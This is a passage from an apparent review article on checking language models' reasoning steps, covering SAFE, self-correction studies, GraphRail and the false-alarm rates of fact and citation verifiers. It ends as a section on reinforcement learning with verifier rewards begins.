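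Part of what the scores added came from the retrieved documents. A version of Med-PRM without retrieval beat the scorers trained on sampled labels, which shows that judging steps directly helps even without documents. Adding documents improved it further. Some of the benefit of judging steps directly probably came from Gemini, which is a stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B and whose labels reflected some of its medical judgment.

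The documents helped more on some questions than on others. On MedMCQA, which mostly tests medical knowledge, the trace Med-PRM scored highest was right 63.4% of the time, the same as a majority vote. On diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the vote.

Yun and colleagues gave the documents only to the scorer. They didn't test majority voting over 64 traces from a model that had read the same documents before writing them. If that did as well as Med-PRM, the documents would be useful but the step scores would be unnecessary.

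## Does checking each step while the model is still reasoning give better answers?

When a verifier runs after each step, an error can be caught while only one sentence needs fixing. If it runs only after the trace is finished, correcting an early error can mean redoing every step that depends on it.

Checking during reasoning could help more in longer traces. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being right, a four-step trace has about a 66% chance of containing no errors (0.9⁴). A verifier that fixed half the errors as they occurred, and never spoiled a correct step, would raise that to 81% (0.95⁴). In the editing experiment by Lu and colleagues, corrections near the start of a trace had more effect than later ones, which also supports checking early. However, the answer doesn't seem to depend on most of the faulty steps in long traces, so a verifier that stops at every error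 will often interrupt the model unnecessarily.

### How SAFE checks a step

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) presents a step-by-step verifier for multi-hop questions. (The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, also called SAFE, is unrelated.) The model that answers the question, called the generator, receives ten passages and writes one step at a time. Each step may take one fact from one passage, draw one inference from earlier steps, or give the final answer. A valid step corresponds to a triple of the form (entity, relation, entity), such as (Texas, population in 2021, 29.53m). The verifier therefore doesn't have to split long sentences into claims.

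After each step, the verifier reads the question *q*, the passages *e* and the steps so far, and returns three things:

(yₜ, dₜ, gₜ) = F(q, e, s₁, …, sₜ).

Here yₜ is the verdict on step *t*, dₜ is a diagnosis that explains the verdict, and gₜ is guidance on what to write next. The verdict is either "correct" or an error from one of four categories:

- Procedural: the step is off topic, repeats an earlier one, does no work, or continues after the answer is already clear.
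- Attribution: the passages contradict the step or don't support it, or the step overlooks a fact they contain. This category also covers facts that the generator uses before establishing their connection to the question.
- Logical: the inference doesn't follow.
- Final answer: the answer doesn't match the steps before it.

SAFE's verifier looks for procedural errors before it checks whether a step is true, and it reports only the first error it finds. The generator then rewrites the step using the feedback. The standard setup allows at most three retries and ten steps.

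One question was which of two films, *Un'estate ai Caraibi* or *Her Honor, the Governor*, had the director who died earlier. The generator began by correctly stating when Chester Withey died, but no step had established that he directed either film. When the generator checked its own work, it accepted this step and eventually answered "Chester Withey" instead of a film title. SAFE's verifier rejected the step and told the generator to identify the director of *Her Honor, the Governor* first. After doing so, the generator gave the right title.

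### Training the verifier

The verifier is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that Kwon and colleagues trained on questions from three benchmarks: 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, created the training examples in four stages:

1. It extracts triples from the passages that a question depends on, and merges different names for the same thing, such as "USA" and "United States".
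2. It looks for a chain of triples that leads from the question to the known answer. If it finds none, the researchers discard the question.
3. It writes a correct trace for each remaining question.
4. It replaces a correct step in some traces with an error of a chosen type, and adds a diagnosis and guidance.

The researchers trained a first version of the verifier on these examples and looked for mistakes it kept making, such as confusing similar names. They then added 848 harder examples targeting those mistakes, for a total of about 11,500, which raised the generators' average accuracy by 2.9 points. Adding 5,300 examples from discarded questions lowered that accuracy by 2.6 points, so this kind of verifier is sensitive to bad labels.

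### What SAFE added

The main test used 1,000 questions from each benchmark and five generators with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In the unchecked condition, the generator wrote steps in the same format with no verifier. In the self-verification condition, it judged and revised each of its own steps. The figures are average accuracies over the three benchmarks, with gpt-oss-120b judging whether each answer had the right meaning:

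| Generator | Unchecked | Self-verification | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 74.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 74.1% | 84.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 8.8 points is relative to the unchecked average. The average gain over the better of the two baselines for each generator is 7.3 points. SAFE helped most on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.6% on MuSiQue and from 85.5% to 90.3% on HotpotQA.

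The first judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also written the verifier's training examples, so Kwon and colleagues repeated the scoring with Llama-3.3-70B. SAFE still came first with every generator. But the self-verification score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.3% to 56.2%, which is too large a drop for the change of judge to explain. On MuSiQue, the second judge accepted only 41.8% of this model's answers, although 44.1% had matched the correct answer word for word in the first scoring. The two scores probably come from different runs. A smaller test in the same paper gives 56.7%, so we don't know whether self-verification helped or harmed this model.

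SAFE's advantage was smaller with two stronger generators, which the researchers tested on 100 questions per benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.0% (nine more correct answers out of 300), and GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 86.7% to 90.0% (ten more). All of GPT-5.4 mini's net gain came from 2WikiMultihopQA, where it gained 12 points. Its score didn't change on HotpotQA and fell by two points on MuSiQue.

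### Is the verifier checking or leading?

SAFE's verifier helps plan the solution as well as check it. It gives guidance even after correct steps, and the generator is instructed to prioritize this guidance. For example, once the generator has established one director's date of death, the verifier can direct it to look for the other's.

The verifier's guidance was more useful than its diagnosis. Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.9% accuracy when the verifier gave only a diagnosis and 85.4% when it gave only guidance. The corresponding figures were 81.9% and 85.5% for Gemma 3 12B, and 84.3% and 85.9% for Qwen3 8B. Adding the diagnosis to the guidance made no difference on average, but diagnosis alone was still better than no checking for all three models.

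All five generators reached 84–86% with SAFE, although their scores without it ranged from 67% to 81%. Kwon and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains come from external verification and not from any particular generator. But the same pattern would appear if the verifier were leading every generator through the same solution. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have had the verifier output nothing after correct steps, or trained the generators on the same examples and tested them without the verifier.

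Most of the verifier's flags (64.1%) were for procedural errors, so at most about 36% could have been for unsupported claims, bad inferences and wrong final answers combined. The verifier stops at the first error, so a procedural flag can also hide a false claim. SAFE is therefore partly a way of keeping small models on topic, which stronger models may need less.

The test conditions favored SAFE in three ways. The verifier was trained on the training questions of the same benchmarks. The ten passages always included the ones needed for the answer. The researchers also removed test questions for which their pipeline couldn't find a chain of triples, which was 3.1% of the candidates from HotpotQA, 7.2% from 2WikiMultihopQA and 14.2% from MuSiQue. Some of these questions were faulty, such as one whose answer key gave a director's nationality as Lebanese when the passage called her Palestinian.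 But the filter also rejected some questions that the passages clearly answered, and a deployed system can't choose its questions this way.

In another experiment, the researchers removed one necessary passage and trained the verifier to recognize missing evidence and write a search query. They then gave the generator the top three keyword search results. Three generators averaged 44.9% accuracy without the search and 85.8% with it. The same models averaged 87.2% in a separate small test with all the passages supplied, so the searches must usually have found the missing passage.

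The 41-point gain mostly measures how much the missing passage matters. An ordinary system could search for the user's question before answering, without a verifier, but the experiment didn't test such a system. Feedback may also help less when the model is already searching. GraphRail, the verifier in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026), had mixed results when it returned its verdicts to search agents.

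### Can a model check itself?

SAFE's results add to a dispute over whether models can correct their own reasoning without outside help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-4 answer a question, review its answer and then answer again. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), commonsense questions (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA without its passages:

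| Condition | Model calls | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| After one review | 3 | 91.5% | 79.5% | 49.0% |
| After two reviews | 5 | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |
| Reviews only while the answer is wrong | varies | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |

Like earlier studies that had reported gains from self-correction, the test in the last row uses the answer key to stop as soon as the model is right, so a review can never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, even a model that guessed would improve if it were told which guesses were wrong. Without the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Huang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the wrong options often look relevant and the request for a review nudges the model to switch.

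When copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to GSM8K problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses. A majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Most of the benefit of debate could therefore have come from sampling more answers.

Newer models sometimes correct themselves. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the traces of open models, which often repaired them as they continued. Models with no special training to write long traces did this too.

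In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, Zhang (2026) tested revision in 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks what causal conclusions follow from correlations. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, gained 6.5 points and Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5. Llama's first answers were right only 17.4% of the time, so its second attempt may mainly have made up for a poor first one.

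Zhang's formula helps to explain why the results differ so much. Let *A* be the accuracy of the first answers, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − A) × R − A × H.

When Llama 3.1 70B revised its BoolQ answers, it fixed 35.0% of the wrong ones and spoiled only 5.4% of the right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because 89% of its first answers were already right. At these rates, revision would help any model whose first answers were right less than about 87% of the time. Self-correction can therefore stop helping as models improve, even if they don't get worse at it. They may also get worse at it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write* (2026) cites a study by Li which found that stronger models fix a smaller share of their own errors, because those errors are deeper.

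A model also can't get a missing fact by rethinking its answer. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applied Chain-of-Verification, in which a model answers check questions separately from its draft, to four models without tools. The error rate for molecular formulas fell only from 21.7% to 18.8%, and the rate for crystal symmetry groups rose from 5.8% to 6.0%. The models lacked the reference values they needed to recognize their mistakes.

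Using a different model as the checker might help even without new evidence. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to medical questions about images, without revealing which model had written each answer. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. But *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) reanalyzed reviews by models from early 2024 and found that adding a second model raised the share of errors found by only 0.5 points compared with two reviews by the same model (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2).

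*VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can usefully check its own work if the check gives it something new, such as a source to look up, a conflicting answer from another attempt, or a narrower task. In the SAFE experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini each lost about seven right answers out of 300 when they checked their own steps. A missing source can't explain these losses, because the generators already had the passages.

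The SAFE result for Qwen3 8B is the most informative here because SAFE's verifier started as the same model. Accuracy was 77.5% when the ordinary version checked itself and 86.3% when the trained version checked it. So training the verifier on thousands of labeled steps may matter more than using a separate model. Testing an untrained second model as the verifier would help settle this, but Kwon and colleagues didn't do so.

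### Revising the plan as well as the step

Rewriting a failed step won't help if the plan behind it was wrong. *VoG* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for questions whose answers are in a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples. The system, Verify-on-Graph, first writes a complete plan in which each step has a reason, a search to perform and a prediction of what the search will find.

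Suppose the question is which currency people use in the country with a certain national anthem. The plan might be to find the country first and then its currency. If the first search returns the anthem's language instead of a country, the result doesn't match the prediction, so the system rewrites the rest of the plan before continuing.

To rewrite the plan, the system decides how much information to give the model. It can supply only the latest search result, add the relations that the next step could follow, or include the whole plan and all the results so far. A multi-armed bandit algorithm makes this choice. It favors the option that has worked best so far, but sometimes tries the others in case they work better.

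An online summary of *VoG* (2026) gives the following scores on three question sets, where an answer must match the correct one exactly. PoG is an earlier system that also searches a knowledge graph:

| Model and system | CWQ | WebQSP | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with PoG | 75.0% | 87.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4 with VoG | 77.6% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with PoG | 46.0% | 58.5% | 46.2% |
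| Qwen2.5-7B with VoG | 53.3% | 67.3% | 52.8% |

As with SAFE, the stronger model gained less. A test with GPT-3.5 gives more direct evidence that the checks help. Removing verification and revision lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 51.7% on CWQ, from 83.2% to 72.1% on WebQSP and from 63.0% to 55.8% on WebQuestions. Because the test removed both together, it doesn't show how much detecting a mismatch would help without a new plan.

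Checking after the model has answered may work just as well on these questions. In *Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph*, Shi, Fu and colleagues have the model answer first and then revise its answer using triples from the graph. With GPT-4, they report 79.3% on CWQ and 91.2% on WebQSP, slightly more than VoG, although the two systems may not have been scored the same way.

### Calls, tokens and delay

SAFE uses one model call to write each step and another to check it, so it makes about twice as many calls as unchecked generation even if every step passes. With retries, it averaged fewer than 15 calls per question. Allowing more than three retries brought almost no further gain. Self-verification needed many more calls as the retry limit rose, but its accuracy improved little.

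Each call must also include the passages and the earlier steps. Across 3,000 questions, the input came to 144.2 million tokens, or about 48,000 per question. Most of this text stays the same from one call to the next, so the server can reuse its earlier computations. Kwon and colleagues found that the server then had to process only 11% of the tokens, about 5,300 per question.

Even with reused computations, SAFE's generator must wait for the verifier to accept each step before starting the next. A system that samples several complete traces can generate them in parallel. Kwon and colleagues report the number of calls and tokens but not the running time. They also didn't compare SAFE with a majority vote over unchecked traces using the same total compute, the comparison that undermined the case for debate.

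Searching separately for each verdict takes even longer. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) cites earlier work in which searching in several rounds gave the most accurate answers but was several times slower than a single search. Another study it cites found that accuracy stopped improving after about three searches, and a third found that searching at every step was not the best policy.

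A system can save time by checking only the answers that seem to need it, but it has to pick the right ones. Zhang trained classifiers to decide from the first answer whether it was worth revising. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising only the selected ones left it at 56.1%. *Think Again or Think Longer* (2026) proposes sending only selected answers to an external verifier. This would limit the extra delay to those answers, but the verifier would help only if it rarely overturned correct ones.

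## How often are the verifiers themselves wrong?

A verifier can miss a false step, which leaves the error in the trace, or flag a correct one. A false alarm wastes a search or a reviewer's time, and a model that rewrites the flagged step may replace a true statement with a false one. To count these mistakes, researchers need traces in which people have already marked the errors.

### Tests on labeled steps

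Jacovi and colleagues released REVEAL, an early collection of this kind, in 2024. It has 1,002 traces, with 3,360 steps in total, that three language models wrote in answer to 704 questions. Annotators marked whether each step was relevant, then checked its facts against up to three Wikipedia passages and its inferences against the earlier steps.

Five people labeled most items, and they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. The researchers moved another 224 traces to a separate set because each had a step on which no three annotators chose the same label, so the remaining 1,002 traces are the clearer cases. Many of the disputes over those 224 traces were about how much background knowledge to assume, or about units and calculations.

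The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the different labels so that a common label doesn't dominate:

| Verifier | Fact supported or not | Fact supported, contradicted or undecided | Inference valid or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (11B), trained to judge entailment | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| FacTool | 71.1 | – | – |

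A verifier that accepted every inference would score about 45 in the last column. The specialized T5 model was the best at deciding whether a passage supported a fact, but it was hardly better than this baseline on inferences. The general models did better on inferences, but tended to accept invalid ones. They also did poorly when they judged a whole trace in a single decision. GPT-3 scored 35.6 with this method and 71.9 when the researchers combined its verdicts on the separate steps.

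Those models are long out of date. Pham and colleagues tested newer ones in 2026 on 2,044 steps, where pairs of annotators agreed much more closely (Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, was 0.82). Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 81.5, GPT-5.4 78.5, the open model Gemma-4-31B 77.5, and Llama 3.1 8B only 45.8. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had the best F1 score, 73.1, at judging whether text, images and other media supported a claim.

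The scores from Pham and colleagues probably understate how well these models do on ordinary traces, because the researchers chose traces on which three judge models had disagreed. That selection especially handicaps Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which were two of the three judges. Gemma-4-31B's score also depended on the prompt. It fell from 77.5 to 68.8 without a list of error types, and to 67.3 when the model had the list but judged one step at a time.

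Some of the verifiers' apparent mistakes are errors in the benchmark labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, including REVEAL, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" were names for the same football club. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76.0 to 86.0, and MiniCheck-7B fell from second place to fifth.

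However, this method of cleaning the labels favors language models. Seo and colleagues inspected only examples where at least one of four models disagreed with the label, so they couldn't find wrong labels that all four models agreed with. They left those four models out of the ranking, but the remaining models may make some of the same mistakes.

The usual mistakes also vary by subject. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a verifier with one billion parameters and sorted its errors. On general claims, its most common error was accepting a false claim because the claim shared words with the document. On scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors came from excessive caution. For example, it rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. On mathematical claims, its most common error was faulty arithmetic. A verifier's error rate on news articles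 may therefore be a poor predictor of its reliability on scientific reasoning.

### GraphRail's three comparisons

All these tests supply the evidence in advance. A search agent, which alternates between reasoning and searching, can also fail by not finding the evidence, or by finding it and not using it. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, by Jeon, Yoo and Lee, presents GraphRail, a verifier designed to distinguish these failures.

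GraphRail uses a small language model to turn the question, the retrieved documents and the reasoning into triples. The question "Which state had more people in 2021, Texas or California?" could become (Texas, population in 2021, *x*) and (California, population in 2021, *y*), where *x* and *y* are unknown. Each triple is a requirement that the agent has to meet. GraphRail then makes three comparisons:

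- Question and documents: has the agent retrieved the required information?
- Question and reasoning: does the reasoning address the requirement?
- Documents and reasoning: do they give the same value?

To match a requirement with another triple, the system computes how similar their known parts are in meaning. The least similar part must score at least 0.60, so a strong match on "Texas" can't make up for a poor match on "population". The language model only extracts triples, and fixed rules produce the verdict. There are six possible diagnoses:

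| Diagnosis | In the documents? | In the reasoning? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Yes | Yes | The two give different values |
| Unsupported | No | Yes | The reasoning gives a value without evidence |
| Grounded | Yes | Yes | No conflict |
| Unused | Yes | No | The reasoning ignores available evidence |
| Open | No | Yes | The reasoning addresses the requirement but gives no value |
| Missing | No | No | Neither covers the requirement |

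If the agent had retrieved the 2021 census release and still wrote that Texas had 39.53 million people, the diagnosis would be "conflict". If it had found only California's figure, the diagnosis for Texas would be "unsupported".

GraphRail also checks other concrete claims in the reasoning against the documents. When it audits a finished trajectory (the whole sequence of reasoning and searches), it judges each claim only by evidence the agent had retrieved before writing it. A trajectory fails if it contains a conflict or an unsupported claim, or if a requirement is still missing at the end. Unused evidence doesn't cause a failure.

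### What the hand-labeled trajectories contained

To test GraphRail, the researchers labeled 500 trajectories from each of three sets of multi-hop questions, with suggestions from a language model. The agent in the table is Search-R1, a model trained to search while it reasons:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 56.2% | 38.8% | 11.2% |
| Trajectories without errors | 45.2% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
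| Right answers with error-free reasoning | 80.4% | 44.9% | 56.3% |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, more than half of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. In 29.9% of the trajectories with correct answers, the agent drew its claim from an irrelevant document, and in 21.6% it made a claim without any evidence.

These percentages also imply that the "error" label covers nearly all wrong answers, as well as right answers with faulty reasoning. On HotpotQA, 54.8% of trajectories contained an error, and about four fifths of those had a wrong answer. A verifier could therefore score well on this test by recognizing wrong answers, even if it rarely detected faulty reasoning behind right ones.

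### A score that rewards flagging everything

Jeon and colleagues argue that recall matters most because an error that goes unnoticed can mislead later searches. They therefore emphasize F6, a version of the F1 score that gives recall much more weight. With precision *P* and recall *R*, the general formula is

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R).

With β = 6, one missed error counts as much as 36 false alarms. The table shows results for Search-R1 on HotpotQA. The last row and last column follow from the published figures:

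| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | F6 | Error-free trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.8 | 56.2 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 14% |
| IBM Granite 8B | 73.9 | 63.1 | 68.1 | 63.4 | 27% |
| GraphRail (4B) | 58.1 | 96.0 | 72.4 | 94.3 | 84% |
| Flag every trajectory | 54.8 | 100 | 70.8 | 97.8 | 100% |

GraphRail has a far higher F6 than the two language models, but flagging every trajectory would score even higher. GraphRail nearly does this, flagging about 84% of the error-free trajectories. On the other two question sets, where errors are more common, flagging everything would also beat every tested verifier on F1 (90.5 against a best of 89.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and 96.8 against 96.4 on MuSiQue).

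A high F6 therefore doesn't show that a verifier can tell good trajectories from bad ones. If a missed error does 36 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best policy on HotpotQA is to recheck every trajectory, which requires no verifier. If it does less harm than that, F6 gives recall too much weight. GPT-4.1-mini misses 44% of the faulty trajectories, but it distinguishes them from good ones much better than GraphRail does.

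### Can GraphRail's diagnoses help an agent?

A verifier with many false alarms could still be useful if its diagnoses help the agent decide what to do next. In a second experiment, GraphRail checked each step as the agent worked and added a fixed message to its input. "Missing" and "open" produced a request for more evidence, "unused" a reminder to use what the agent had found, and "unsupported" and "conflict" a request to reconsider the claim. The figures below are exact match, the share of answers that match the reference answer, without feedback and then with feedback from the 7B version of GraphRail:

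| Agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 56.6 → 57.8 | 38.8 → 46.4 | 11.2 → 13.6 |
| ReSearch | 56.4 → 55.6 | 49.4 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 19.4 |
| ReAct | 42.0 → 40.4 | 42.8 → 41.0 | 7.6 → 11.0 |

Search-R1 improved substantially on 2WikiMultihopQA, and the two smaller versions of GraphRail gave almost the same result. ReAct, however, got worse on two of the three datasets with every version. The researchers suggest that this happened because ReAct's input format mixes the feedback with the retrieved text.

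The experiment's only baseline was no feedback, so we can't tell how much the accuracy of the diagnoses mattered. A message telling the agent to look for more evidence might help even if the system sent it at random. An experiment with randomly chosen messages would settle this.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a low false-alarm rate can lead a verifier to reject many long traces that contain no errors. In the earlier example, a verifier that wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps rejected about 40% of flawless ten-step traces. It would reject 85% of flawless traces with 37 claims, roughly the average in the successful DeepSeek-R1 traces that Lu and colleagues studied. To reject only 5% of flawless ten-claim traces, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per claim. The problem is smaller if false alarms cluster, as when one wrong verdict led ReasonDiag to flag 18 steps in a row.

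Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 5% of steps are false, and a verifier catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the correct steps. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 are false and the verifier catches 40. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct steps. Only 40 of its 135 flags are right, a precision of about 30%. In general,

precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f),

where *p* is the share of steps that are false, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

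In this example, catching every false step would raise precision to only 34%, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% would raise it to 81%. If half the steps were false, as in many test sets, the same verifier's precision would be 89%. On the successful DeepSeek-R1 traces, where fewer than 1% of claims were false, it would be about 5%.

For a system that checks each step during generation, such as SAFE, every false alarm also adds a rewrite and another check.

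### False alarms about citations

The effect is clear in a simpler task, checking whether the references in a scientific paper are real. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested verifiers on real references and on references with an invented or altered detail, such as a false title or swapped authors. The benchmark does not test reasoning or whether the cited paper supports a claim.

Slightly more than half of the references in the main test were faulty. The researchers consider 2% a realistic rate for papers submitted to a conference. The last column below applies the formula above to that rate:

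| Verifier | Recall | Real references flagged | Precision if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 looks strong on the benchmark, where about 87% of its flags are right. But if only 2% of references were faulty, about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best precision in the table, but it misses more than half of the faulty references.

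Access to databases helped the models find more errors but also increased false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate more than tripled. Kim and colleagues explain that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database didn't contain it, although each database lacks many real papers. They recommend flagging a missing reference only when several databases lack it.

False-alarm rates can also change with the date of the material and the wording of the prompt. For papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%, apparently because the model flagged papers it hadn't seen in training. In a smaller test, rewording only the prompt changed the models' rates by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed their ranking.

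The best results came from bibtex-updater, a program that passed uncertain cases to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as that model, it caught 99.0% of faulty references and flagged 3.7% of real ones. If 2% of references were faulty, only about 35% of its flags would be right. The researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper bound.

### Auditing a medical fact checker

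Most studies of working fact-checking systems treat the verifier's verdicts as correct. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had people check the verdicts. GPT-5.4 answered from memory 160 questions about European cardiology guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared each claim with five retrieved passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that failed. The system checked finished answers rather than reasoning traces, but a trace checker has the same stages.

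The researchers ran the system three times with each of four search setups, which produced 606 flags on the first pass. Their audit found that:

- 284 of the flagged claims were false.
- 235 were consistent with the guidelines, so the verifier was wrong.
- 50 were correct according to another source.
- 37 followed a different version of the guidelines.

The verifier's precision was 47%. A practicing internist reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five errors. In one, an answer gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

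That percentage applies to 14,274 accepted claims, which implies about 450 missed errors. The verifier caught 284, so its recall was roughly 39%. The same figures imply that about 5% of all the claims were false and that the verifier flagged only about 2% of the correct ones, yet more than half of its flags were wrong.

A single run of the check caught 36–41% of the distinct false claims in the audit, and three runs together caught 71–80%. But the audit included only false claims that at least one run had flagged, so the true share caught is lower in both cases.

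The verifier's false alarms also caused new errors. Of 75 distinct claims it wrongly rejected, 15 became false when the model rewrote them. Among the flagged claims that remained in the final answers, 49 were false, and corrections had introduced 17 of those.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure covers only claims that the verifier still flagged at the end. The verifier also missed about 450 errors on the first pass, almost one for every four answers, and nothing prompted the system to correct them.

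### Mistakes that the judge and the generator share

A second verifier helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4, which had also written the answers, judge the claims again from the same passages. It rejected 11 of 300 claims that the first verifier had accepted (3.7%) and 113 of the 235 that the first verifier had wrongly flagged (48%). If the two models' mistakes were independent, these rates should be similar.

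The models may share mistakes because both come from OpenAI, because they read the same passages, or because some claims are hard for any model to judge. The experiment can't separate these causes.

If the system had flagged a claim only when both models rejected it, its precision would have risen from 47% to 61%, but it would no longer have caught 50 of the 284 false claims. GPT-5.4 had written those 50 claims itself and failed to reject them even when its prompt included passages from the guidelines.

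The internist found errors in 3 of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed, but in only 2 of the other 89. The sample is small, but it suggests that a person with limited time should first check the claims on which the models disagree.

Yu and colleagues warn that a judge may make the same errors as the generator if the two come from the same model family or had similar training. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of language models in economic theory, gives the example of a flawed lemma that both the proposing model and the checking model accept, in which case nothing in the process would reveal the flaw. A failed attempt to refute a claim gives it some support but doesn't prove it.

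The same problem can affect training data. Pham and colleagues had three models label the steps of 160,000 traces, and drew their training examples from the traces on which the models agreed most. Two of the three models belonged to the Qwen3.5 family, so some of the agreement may reflect shared mistakes. They used human labels for their test set, which protects the test scores from this problem.

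### More accurate, or only more cautious?

A system can use even an imperfect verifier to decide which answers to release. To judge such a system, we need to know both its selective risk (the error rate among released answers) and its coverage (the share of questions it answers).

On HotpotQA, 23% of the trajectories that GraphRail passed contained an error, compared with 38% of those that GPT-4.1-mini passed and 55% of all trajectories. But GraphRail passed only 9% of the trajectories, while GPT-4.1-mini passed 63%.

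Leaving out undecided cases can also make a verifier look better. The program bibtex-updater reached a verdict on 86% of the references in the HALLMARK test, and it caught 99.2% of the faulty ones among those. When Kim and colleagues counted each undecided reference as accepted, that figure fell to 82.0%.

Comparing a system with one that withholds the same number of answers at random can show whether it is accurate or only cautious. Random withholding lowers coverage but leaves the expected selective risk unchanged. The logic checker VeriCoT clearly does better than random withholding on ProofWriter. Out of every 100 questions, releasing only the answers whose traces passed would give about 43 right answers and 3 wrong ones, while releasing the same number at random would give about 34 right and 11 wrong. On the tax-law questions, VeriCoT would release about 13 right answers and 2 wrong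 ones, compared with about 12 right and 3 wrong for random selection. Almost all of the reduction in wrong answers on the tax-law questions comes from answering fewer of them.

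## Can a verifier's verdicts train a model to reason more truthfully?

Training on a verifier's verdicts can make a model write fewer unsupported steps. The best evidence comes from small models that work from a supplied passage. Their answer accuracy is usually a few percentage points higher than with training on final answers alone. But the training favors any text the verifier accepts, so the verifier's mistakes matter more than when it only checks finished traces.

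### What an answer reward reinforces

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, and the training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of *G* traces for the same question, and each trace gets a reward Rᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each trace:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) ÷ std(R₁, …, R_G),

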